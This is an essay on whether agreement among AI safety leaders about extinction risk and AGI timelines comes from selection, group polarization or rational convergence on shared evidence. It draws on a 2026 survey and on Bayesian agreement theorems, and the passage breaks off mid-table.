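# Rational convergence on shared evidence as an explanation of agreement about AI risk

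## The agreement to be explained and three explanations of it

People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, tend to put a higher probability on a global catastrophe from AI than other experts do, and they expect very capable AI sooner. There are two familiar explanations for this agreement. Worried people may join the field while unworried people stay away, or like-minded colleagues may talk each other into stronger views. A third possible explanation, rational convergence on shared evidence, is that these people saw the same arguments and observations, drew the right conclusions from them, and therefore reached roughly the same views.

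The cause of the agreement matters to outsiders deciding how far to trust the field. They have some reason to share the belief if evidence produced the agreement, but the number of people who agree adds very little support for the belief if the agreement came from a hiring filter.

### Who agrees, and on what

A good recent record of these beliefs comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects). The organizers polled attendees in February 2026, before the event, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median probability given to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment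 before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set from 5% to 95%.

The organizers also asked for timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organizers defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers adopt it. The median answer was 2033, the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045.

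Respondents agreed much more closely on timelines than on risk. The middle half expected AGI five to ten years from early 2026, a range of a factor of two. Their risk estimates differed by more than a factor of three in the middle half, and the extremes covered nearly the whole scale. The comparison is rough because years and probabilities have no common unit. Nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or higher, which is hardly agreement with the colleague who put it at 5%. But all 59 thought the danger was more than negligible.

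Respondents who gave identical answers may still have held different views. The question about risk did not mention AI, and one respondent's probability came mostly from the knock-on effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. Respondents can also give similar median years while each is unsure of the date. A commenter on the post, Buck, distinguished the spread of many people's medians from the spread of one person's beliefs. The second can be enormous. Another commenter noted that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for artificial superintelligence were 2027 and 2195.

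AI researchers at large give lower estimates of the danger than this circle does, and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) give still lower ones. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that research on catastrophic AI risk often meets skepticism, even from experts.

### The dispute over the summit's sample

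The write-up concedes that its respondents are a self-selected group who had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One commenter, Jan, went further and described an echo chamber. In Jan's account, the organizers invite people partly because they hold a certain cluster of ideas, ask them to read memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, poll them, and then present the result as what the leaders of the field think. Jan guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

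OllieRodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted the first part as fair for an event about existential risk but disagreed more firmly about the memos. OllieRodriguez replied that the organizers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and that many attendees would have thought about the questions long before. Many had also probably answered before they read the memos, though OllieRodriguez admitted to not having full data on whether they had, which would settle how much the reading mattered. Jan's complaint about the memos concerned only the promotion of one priority, the risk of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 did want more resources for it. The complaint gives no particular reason to think that the memos changed anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction or the date of AGI.

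So the two sides hardly disagree about the invitations. Another commenter listed at least five schools of thought that care about existential risk, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

### Selection

Selection makes a group's beliefs alike through who joins, stays or leaves, without anyone having to change their mind. For example, among thirty machine-learning researchers, twenty-six might put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% and four might put it at 25%. If a safety institute opens and only those four apply, a visitor to the institute will find four experts who all say 25%.

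Real filters are seldom this crude. *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, an essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one that works through argument. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find it promising stay for a second round, where they hear replies to their objections, and the rest leave. How strong an argument seems to any one person depends partly on chance. If half the audience leaves after each of five rounds, about 31 of 1,000 people remain. Nearly all of them are believers, so most people who have engaged deeply with the case accept it. If all 1,000 had heard every round, most might have stayed unconvinced. The believers also gain a misleading sense of security, because the skeptics left at different points and each skeptic's objection looks mistaken to almost everyone who knows the reply.

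The same thing can happen to timelines. In a comment on the summit survey, titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Selection can also affect who answers a survey. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an earlier poll of people working on long-term AI risk, drew 44 answers from about 117 people, with a warning that their views may have affected who replied.

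### Enclave polarization

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the second explanation from social psychology into law. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) defines group polarization as a deliberating group moving toward a more extreme position in the direction its members already leaned. The term is slightly misleading, because the members converge on a position more extreme than their earlier average rather than splitting into two camps. Enclave polarization is this process among people who were already like-minded and talk mostly to one another.

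*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens, in groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, the conservatives became more conservative, and views within the groups became less diverse. If the same thing had happened in the AI risk field, one would expect its members to be both unusually worried and unusually united.

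Sunstein gives two mechanisms. People want to look good to the group and to themselves, so they adjust their position once they learn where the others stand; merely seeing the others' positions, with no discussion, produced about half the shift that discussion did in experiments on risk-taking. The other mechanism is a limited pool of arguments. Members who lean one way will think of more reasons on that side, so each of them hears mostly new reasons to go further. (If attendees vote on which memos to read, as they did at the summit, the group's leaning can shape the pool directly.)

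Suppose four researchers who share an office put the probability of catastrophe at 18%, 18%, 14% and 5%, while most of their colleagues elsewhere say 2%. The fourth knows of a reassuring result but doesn't mention it, because it would spoil the mood. The other three repeat one another's points, and everybody counts each repetition as a new reason. After a year, all four say 25%.

### Rational convergence

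Rational convergence means that beliefs grow more alike because people update correctly on the same evidence. "Correctly" has a standard meaning here, which comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before taking in some evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false:

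posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. They then learn of a test result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, and their posterior probability is 25%.

In the third example, four researchers all start at 10%, and each then makes a different observation. The likelihood ratios are 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the last being evidence against the claim. Working alone, they arrive at 18%, 18%, 14% and 5%. Then they share their observations. If the observations are independent given whether the claim is true, the ratios multiply to 3, and all four researchers move to 25%.

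The figures before and after are the same as in the shared office. In both cases everyone finished above the highest estimate anyone held at the start, so a shift of that kind does not prove that a group has talked itself into its conclusion. The cases differ in what people told each other. In one, they shared the reassuring result and counted each observation once.

The researchers in the example end up agreeing because they all start at 10%. If a fifth researcher starts at 50% and accepts the same combined ratio of 3, that researcher moves to 75% while the others move to 25%. All five have updated correctly on the same evidence, yet the gap has grown from 40 percentage points to 50. Shared evidence will bring such people close together if it is strong enough to push them all toward 0% or 100%, but the summit's median of 25% is far from both. A defender of rational convergence therefore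 has to suppose either that safety researchers began with fairly similar priors and pooled what they separately knew, or that they came to see the evidence in a new way.

### Why a snapshot cannot decide

All three stories end with four people at 25%, so a survey taken only at the end would give the same result for each. Statisticians face the same problem when they study social networks. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that researchers generally cannot use observational data to separate the tendency of similar people to form ties, people's influence on one another, and the effect of a person's own traits on their behavior unless they make strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds a cause closer to shared evidence, which is that people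 with ties to each other also tend to have the same surroundings. In one of its examples, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both have recently been injured, and both then change weight because of their injuries. An observer who saw only the friendship and the weight changes might conclude that one student had influenced the other.

### The case for the third explanation

Scientists agree about many things, and people rarely suspect them of having talked each other into it. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* gives the example of HIV as the cause of AIDS, which almost all researchers accept, though a few still dissent. The natural explanation is that the evidence is good. By the same reasoning, people who have studied the dangers of AI for years should agree with each other more than people who have only glanced at the subject. Their views should also differ from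 those of people who lack some of their knowledge. So neither their agreement nor their distance from outside opinion is by itself a sign of bias.

That much seems right, but it only makes the third explanation a serious possibility. Miller holds that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He gives conditions for this: the parties share standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and the people who agree are socially diverse. In complaining about the summit, Jan comes close to saying that the last condition isn't met.

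The closer agreement on timelines gives limited support to convergence. New systems and test scores provide public evidence about the speed of AI progress, but there is no such evidence yet about how machines far more capable than today's will behave. People who learn from shared observations should therefore agree more about when AGI will arrive than about the chance of doom. But titotal's point also predicts close agreement on timelines, if people who expect AGI late never enter the field.

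All three explanations can be true of the same people. A researcher might join the field with a risk estimate of 15%, when most colleagues say 2%, and reach 25% after some years in it. In odds, the researcher's initial estimate is almost nine times that of most colleagues. Good evidence and office talk would together account for the later increase, which is a factor of about two. The processes can also reinforce one another. Sunstein (1999) notes in *The Law of Group Polarization* that members who dislike where a group is heading may leave, and that their exit strengthens the shift among those who stay.

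Even if these people reasoned well, their conclusion could be false. Miller uses the term "epistemic misfortune" for cases in which people have good grounds, or seem to, but something keeps misleading them, as when the available evidence happens to point the wrong way. Four researchers who pool their observations without error can still reach the same false belief. Sunstein makes a similar point about polarization, where people may respond rationally to the arguments they hear and be led into error by them. Agreement that arises in other ways can also be correct. The four who applied to the institute because they were already worried may have been the first to see a real danger, and the four in the shared office may have landed on the right number despite their bad habits.

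## What agreement theorems prove and what they leave open

Rational convergence requires people to start from similar priors and pool what they know. Economists and mathematicians have studied idealized people of this kind since the 1970s, and their best-known result is that such people cannot knowingly disagree. The proof is sound, but it depends on conditions that no real group of researchers fully meets.

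### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two have quite different information.

A *common prior* means that the two people would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. They must also update by Bayes' theorem, which here means discarding the possibilities they have ruled out and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who watch something happen, and see each other watching, have common knowledge of it. Aumann adds that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge.

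The proof starts from a list of possible states of the world. A person's information sorts the states into groups: Alice knows which of her groups contains the true state, but cannot tell the states within it apart. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Then there is some set of states, C, that both are sure contains the true one, and everywhere in C Alice's figure is *a* and Bob's is *b*. C must be made up of whole groups of Alice's, because if one of her groups lay partly outside C she could not always be sure that the state was inside it. In each of those groups the claim has probability *a*. The probability of the claim given C alone is an average of these figures, so it is also *a*. The same reasoning with Bob's groups gives *b*. But two people with a common prior can have only one probability for the claim given C:

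*a* = P(claim | C) = *b*

Cowen and Hanson explain the idea without symbols in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). They imagine an Alice who has forgotten everything except that the true state is in C. She knows she had a good reason to say *a*, but not what it was, so she still says *a*. A Bob in the same condition still says *b*. The two now have the same information and the same priors, so *a* and *b* must be equal.

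Aumann's own illustration is a coin of unknown bias, where Alice and Bob think every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Alice gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while Bob gets tails and says 1/3. Once they exchange figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. It gets harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads in four tosses also lead to 2/3, so the figure does not reveal how much evidence lies behind it, and Alice and Bob may need several more exchanges. (Two researchers who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% may likewise have very different amounts of evidence.)

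### Reaching agreement one announcement at a time

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied how people could reach common knowledge. Two people with a common prior take turns stating their current probability for a claim, and each updates on what the other has said. Every informative statement rules out some states, so if there are finitely many states, the two must eventually stop changing their minds, and at that point they agree.

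In a simple example, there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and a claim that is true in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. Each knows which states the other can tell apart.

| Statement | What the listener can infer | States Alice still allows | States Bob still allows |
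|---|---|---|---|
| (before they speak) | | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | Nothing, as she would say 1/2 in any state | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | The state is not 4, which Alice knew | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | The state is not 3, or she would now say 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | Nothing new | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Alice and Bob tell each other their probability estimates without giving reasons. Alice says 1/2 twice, and Bob changes his mind only after the second time, because he learns that hearing his estimate of 1/3 did not change hers.

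Aumann used these same states to show that knowing each other's posteriors isn't enough to guarantee agreement. Before anyone speaks, Bob can work out that Alice's posterior is 1/2, since it is 1/2 in every state. Alice has ruled out state 4, so she can work out that Bob's is 1/3. They know each other's posteriors and still disagree. But Bob thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1, so the posteriors are not common knowledge.

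Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two rational people repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), they proved that any finite exchange of probabilities could have come from two perfectly rational people, as long as nobody contradicts a statement of complete certainty. In one example, both people say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. Irrational people could produce any of these exchanges too, so the figures alone cannot show whether the speakers were rational. The proof constructs a prior and private information to fit each exchange, and some of these would be far-fetched for real people.

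Many conversations together are easier to test than one. Suppose a listener shares the speakers' prior and has heard everything up to Alice's latest figure. The listener's best forecast of Bob's next figure is then simply Alice's figure. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, gives an example in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice answers 90%. One might expect Bob to creep up to 10% or 15% out of respect for a friend. If the two are Bayesians with a common prior, he should on average go all the way to 90%. (Aaronson presents this as Alice's own expectation, which is too strong. In the four-state example Alice says 1/2 knowing that Bob will answer 1/3. Averaged over all four states, though, his answer is 1/2.)

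Real people fail this test. Cowen and Hanson point out that a person in an argument can usually predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own, and laboratory experiments have also found that disagreements persist in this way. Ordinary arguments are therefore not the exchanges that these theorems describe.

### Agreement that leaves information unused

If we change what Alice and Bob know, they can agree immediately without learning anything from each other. There are again four equally likely states, and the claim is true in 1 and 4. Alice knows whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob knows whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Whatever the state, each of them has two states left to consider, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, so both say the probability is 1/2, however many times they exchange estimates. But if the state were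 1 and they shared what they knew, Alice would say it was 1 or 2, Bob would say it was 1 or 3, and both would know it was 1.

A safety test with two versions would have the same structure. One engineer knows which version leaked into an AI model's training data, and another knows which version the evaluators used. The test result is worthless if the versions match. Each engineer puts the chance of a match at 50%, so they agree, even though combining what they know would tell them whether the versions match.

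Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that agreement can fall short in this way, but they showed that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process leads in a single step to the estimate that the two people would have reached by sharing their information directly. The engineers' problem arises only when the probabilities balance exactly. If the four states had probabilities of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, Alice would say 51% in one case and 49% in the other, and her estimate would reveal what she knew. But this relies on people stating and reading probabilities very precisely. If Alice rounded to the nearest 10%, she would say 50% in both cases.

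*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition under which even approximate agreement between two people guarantees that their estimates are accurate, meaning close to what they would believe if each knew the other's information. Such estimates may still be far from what actually happens. The condition is that the two people's information be *substitutes*, so that Alice's information is worth less to someone who already has Bob's. Two people who have read the same report hold perfect substitutes, because the second reading adds nothing. The engineers hold complements, because each fact is useless without the other.

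To make this exact, Frongillo and colleagues measure the value of information by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. They then require that

value of Alice's information to someone who has Bob's ≤ value of Alice's information to someone who lacks it

For the engineers, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. The inequality has to hold at the outset and after any narrowing of what Alice might know and what Bob might know. If Alice's possible information forms the rows of a grid and Bob's forms the columns, each narrowing picks out a block of rows and columns, which is why the condition is called *rectangle substitutes*.

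In rough outline, the proof divides the scale from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If Alice and Bob nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so Bob can usually tell which interval Alice's estimate is in. Someone who knew only that interval would gain little from learning the rest of Alice's information, since it could move their estimate only within the interval. Under the substitutes condition, Bob would gain no more than that person, so his estimate is already close to what it would be if he knew everything Alice knows.

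The guarantee is weak at ordinary levels of agreement. If the expected squared gap between two people's estimates is at most 4ε, then each person's expected squared distance from the fully informed estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). If their estimates typically differ by six percentage points, ε is about 0.001 and the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound guarantees a typical error of ten points or less only if their estimates typically differ by less than a hundredth of a point. This is the worst case, and people may do much better in practice.

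Arguments about AI risk may also violate the condition, because in many of them several things must go wrong together. Suppose a disaster requires two independent faults, each with a 50% chance, and each of two experts can check for a different one. Learning the first expert's result cuts the expected squared error by 1/16 for someone who knows neither result, but by 1/8 for someone who already knows the second expert's. Each result is worth more to someone who has the other, so the two are complements. The experts would still do well if they stated exact figures, since one who found no fault would say 0%. Agreement can therefore be accurate when the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

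The choice of disagreement measure also matters for catastrophes. If one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 billion and another at 1 in 100, the squared difference is tiny, although they would want very different precautions. Frongillo and colleagues extend their result to other measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, which registers this difference.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives a way of communicating that works under strictly weaker conditions than rectangle substitutes. It also shows that people who only seek agreement, by telling each other which action they expect to be best, may have to exchange arbitrarily many messages even on problems that need little communication. On problems that need more, the value of the action they settle on can fall exponentially.

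### What it costs to agree

Before starting work on the problem, Aaronson had conjectured that agreement might take an absurdly long conversation, which would explain why honest and rational people go on disagreeing. That turned out to be wrong. For two people with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, this many messages are always enough:

1/(δε²)

Two people need at most 64 messages to bring their estimates within 25 percentage points of each other with 75% probability. For 10 points and 90% probability, the limit is 1,000 messages. The limit does not depend on how much the two people know, so it is the same for experts and beginners.

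The reason is that a message exchanged during serious disagreement has to be informative. Aaronson tracks the average square of each person's estimate, which rises as estimates become better informed and move away from the middle. Until the two people's estimates are close enough, every message raises the larger of the two averages by more than δε². Neither average can exceed 1, so the disagreement has to end within 1/(δε²) messages. The number of messages is of the same order even if people say only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an imaginary listener who has heard the conversation but has no private information.

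Reaching agreement takes much more computation than communication. A perfect Bayesian needs an enormous amount of computation to work out what to say and what to infer from a reply. Aaronson describes a procedure by which people with limited computational ability could imitate a perfect Bayesian so well that no judge could reliably tell the difference. Even for very loose agreement, with ε and δ both at 1/2, the procedure is estimated to take more than 2^36,864 steps. Aaronson adds that later work could probably reduce this a great deal, and that people who have had other conversations would not start from nothing.

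The result has another limit, which better computation would not remove. The probability 1 − δ is calculated from the shared prior, so the result shows that both people expect to agree when they enter the conversation. If the world is in a state to which their prior gives almost no probability, the guarantee does not hold. Still, the length of the conversation was not the obstacle Aaronson had thought it was, so the search for the origins of disagreement returned to priors.

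### Must rational people share a prior?

Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noticed that the theorem could count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". But he didn't consider this evidence conclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic biases.

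Cowen and Hanson ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others, rather than which priors are rational. People readily criticize judges who hear cases they have a stake in, and managers who trust their own judgment over that of better-qualified staff. Yet people commonly believe, on little evidence, that they reason better than those around them. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If everyone has a prior that favors themselves, chance influences on their beliefs will produce endless disagreements. Because people condemn such priors in others, Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. They mean that people deceive themselves, and accept that people mostly believe what they say.

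One reply is that a limited distrust of other people is reasonable and can be enough to sustain most of a disagreement. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes a case in which two people each learn the result of a coin toss from a private source that is right 99% of the time. Each is sure of their own rationality but thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would contradict them whatever the evidence. Their sources happen to conflict. Each then raises their estimate of the chance that the other is irrational from 20% to about 93%, but raises the chance that they are wrong themselves only from 1% to about 5%, so they remain almost as far apart as they began.

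The arithmetic is right, but both people in this story began by trusting themselves more than each other for no stated reason, and Cowen and Hanson object to priors of this kind. Their objection is harder to make against someone who has evidence of being the better judge. Both sides can offer such evidence in disputes about AI risk, since specialists have spent years on the subject and superforecasters have a record of accuracy on other questions. Cowen and Hanson would answer that the two sides should also be able to agree on how much weight to give these credentials.

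Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by asking where priors come from. Two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and they put this down to their different priors. Something gave them those priors, such as genes or upbringing. Hanson has each astronomer imagine holding beliefs about that process before learning which prior they would receive, and calls these beliefs a *pre-prior*. A person is *pre-rational* if their prior is what the pre-prior becomes once they learn who received which prior:

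pre-prior probability of the claim, given everyone's priors = own prior probability of the claim

Now suppose one astronomer thinks the two priors could just as easily have been switched, whatever the size of the universe. Then the universe is equally likely to be finite whether the priors were switched or not. But the condition requires this probability to equal the astronomer's actual prior in one case and the colleague's in the other, so the two priors must be the same. To keep disagreeing, each astronomer has to believe that the process behind their own prior tracked the truth better than the one behind the other's. Genetic inheritance gives them no reason to believe this, because a gene for pessimism, if one existed, would be as likely to pass to a sister as to her brother, however bad the world's prospects. An AI researcher who attributes their own worry, and a colleague's calm, to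 temperament is in the same position as the astronomers.

The argument's weak point is the pre-rationality condition, which requires a person to believe that their prior would have been different only if the facts it concerns had been more or less likely. Anyone who thinks "if I had grown up in the Middle Ages, I would have started from worse assumptions" is therefore not pre-rational, even though the thought seems sensible. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, another LessWrong post, calls the argument "not clearly right" but grants that it would strongly support common priors if it were.

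Aaronson rejects the assumption of a common prior, even as an idealization. Five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over religions, because what the teacher tells them partly sets their priors. Also, nothing seems able to determine which prior is correct. It cannot come from human genes, since it would have to cover the experiences of beings with different genes or none. It might come from a mathematical rule, such as one that favors whatever a short computer program can generate, but then the probabilities would depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. In reply to Hanson, Aaronson argues that Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without being obliged to believe it.

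The best answer to Aaronson is that evidence seldom settles a question completely, so a person who accepts every prior has to accept almost every belief. Cowen and Hanson add that people already insist that one person keep the same prior over time, so that Tuesday's opinions follow from Monday's and whatever the person learned overnight. Aaronson agrees that some priors are more rational than others, and denies only that exactly one is rational. His position seems more defensible, and it is enough to stop Aumann's theorem from applying to everyone, because two people can reasonably disagree if they start from different reasonable priors. However, if their priors are close in a suitable sense and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must also be close.

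### Doubts about common knowledge

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered using Aumann's theorem to stop one overoptimistic member of a group from taking a harmful step that the others would reject, but they had doubts. They thought the assumption of identical priors was problematic, and they pointed out that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to turn everyone's honest estimates into common knowledge. Disagreements also often survive a thorough briefing and joint discussion.

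Cowen and Hanson reply that small departures from these conditions matter little. If both people are highly confident, though not certain, that each has understood the other and is being honest, their estimates must still be close. The two people also don't need to know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge only that Alice's estimate is at least as high as Bob's, the two estimates must be equal. This answers the worry about occasional misunderstandings, but it doesn't help much with people who have never compared estimates or who seriously doubt each other's honesty.

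Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem omits. They are in addition to a common prior and common knowledge of posteriors. For example, people must commonly know *which* prior they share, so it isn't enough for Alice and Bob to have the same prior if Bob is unsure what Alice's is. They must also commonly know that everyone updates by Bayesian conditioning, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. For each of the four, Lederman shows that a natural weakening allows cases in which people with a common prior openly disagree.

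Geanakoplos had already partly answered this in work on people who process information imperfectly. Such a person might draw no conclusion from a dog's failure to bark, as everyone but Sherlock Holmes did. Geanakoplos showed that the theorem still holds provided that people never rule out the true state and their errors meet a technical condition called balance, which is weaker than the perfect self-knowledge in Aumann's model. So people can be somewhat unaware of what they know and still be unable to agree to disagree. This result covers failures of self-knowledge, but not uncertainty about the other person's prior.

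Lederman uses the examples to defend the view that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational opinion. If people with a common prior can still disagree, then disagreement between sensible people does not prove that their priors differ, and Harsanyi could still be right.

### What does not follow

Aumann's theorem gives conditions under which rational people agree, but it doesn't follow that people who agree are rational. Aaronson remarks that two people who ignored all their evidence and said 1/2 to everything would agree before talking to each other. People also agree when they copy one another or when an employer hired them for their opinions. The moderate similarity of views among AI safety leaders doesn't look much like the theorem's prediction either. Under its conditions, everyone would have the same posterior, but the answers of leaders polled before the 2026 summit ranged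 from 5% to 95%. They had not yet compared answers, so this spread doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem also can't explain what similarity there was.

People who agree for good reasons may still be wrong. The two engineers agree on 50% when the true answer is either yes or no, and they could have worked it out together. Sharing all their evidence would fix that, but it would not correct for misleading evidence or a badly mistaken common prior. Aaronson studies only how soon people's estimates match each other, not whether they match reality. Frongillo and colleagues come closer to addressing accuracy, but their target is still the best estimate that the available information allows.

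The theorem also doesn't show that dissenters are irrational. Suppose a safety researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, a skeptic puts it at 1%, and they have argued for weeks without moving. (Organized debates about AI risk have ended with large gaps like this.) It follows only that at least one of the theorem's conditions fails for this pair. One of them may be reasoning badly, though the proof doesn't show which. They may equally have different priors, facts they haven't managed to convey, or doubts about each other's judgment. Even a rational dialogue can look like stubborn disagreement partway through. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe dialogues in which an expert repeats the same figure throughout while the other person's opinion changes, at times moving away from the expert's, before they agree.

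Finally, the theorem does not imply that public evidence alone will make people with different priors agree. The researcher who started at 50% in the earlier example moved further from the others, and a public report can even divide people who began with the same opinion. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* borrows an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which a Mr. N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers, Mr. A and Mr. C, had each put the chance that the drug was safe at 90%. Both think that Mr. N would certainly raise the alarm if it were unsafe. But Mr. A trusts him and sees only a 1% chance that he would raise the alarm about a safe drug, while Mr. C considers him a troublemaker and puts that chance at 99%. After the broadcast, both update correctly, but Mr. A's probability that the drug is safe drops to about 8%, while Mr. C's stays at about 90%.

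## When the same evidence brings different people to the same belief

Aumann's theorem applies to people who share a prior but have different information. AI safety researchers are often closer to the opposite case, because they read many of the same papers and test the same systems but did not all start with the same opinion. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture in mathematical economics, draws this contrast and proves the main theorem for people with different priors and the same data. Shared data will eventually overwhelm most differences between priors, but this can take a very long time, and some differences remain no matter how much data people share.

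### Agreement in the long run

The statistician Leonard Savage gave an early version of this argument in 1954. According to *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), Savage held that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it if the observations are informative. Two such people who see the same observations will therefore eventually agree.

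Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Alice gives the 60% version a prior of 1%, and Bob gives it 50%. Each head multiplies the odds of that version by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the coin does favor heads, the first 100 tosses will have about 20 more heads than tails, which multiplies the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. Alice's probability rises to 97% and Bob's to above 99.9%. The surplus of heads keeps growing with more tosses, so both approach certainty.

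David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. They measured disagreement between two people as the largest gap between their probabilities for any event that could still happen. Suppose Bob gives positive probability to every event that Alice does. Then Alice assigns probability 1 to the gap shrinking to zero as they both see more of the same data. If Alice also gives positive probability to every event that Bob does, then Bob also assigns probability 1 to the gap shrinking to zero.

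The proof in QuantEcon uses the probability that Alice gave in advance to the exact data seen so far, divided by the probability that Bob gave. This ratio rises when Alice predicts the next observation better than Bob and falls when she predicts it worse. Under the theorem's condition, Alice can be sure that the ratio will settle at a positive, finite value. Once it has almost stopped changing, she and Bob must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

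Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the condition as people being "not too opinionated". Mathematicians call it *absolute continuity*, and it has little to do with how close two opinions are. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two people who give an event probabilities of 99% and 1% can satisfy it, but two who give it probabilities of one in a million and zero cannot. Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity and object that it assumes a great deal of agreement at the outset.

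For example, suppose Bob is certain that a coin is fair, while Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that it is fair and a 20% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time. Bob considers every finite run of tosses possible, so he can learn from anything Alice can. If the coin is fair, they will come to agree. If it isn't, Alice will become sure of the bias, while Bob will always attribute the extra heads to luck. Nielsen and Stewart proved that when two people share evidence that eventually settles every question, each must be certain that they will end up in either complete agreement or complete opposition. Here Alice puts the chance of agreement at 80%, and Bob puts it at 100%.

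Bob's certainty also shows that "with probability 1" in these theorems refers to the person's own probability, and that the person can be wrong. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour's complaint that a related theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth.

### Agreement in the short run

Real people have limited evidence. Depending on its strength, it can bring their beliefs closer together or push them further apart, as it did with the researcher who started at 50%. The table shows how the beliefs of people who start at 1% and 50% change when they apply the same likelihood ratio.

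| Likelihood ratio | Started at 1% | Started at 50% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 82 |
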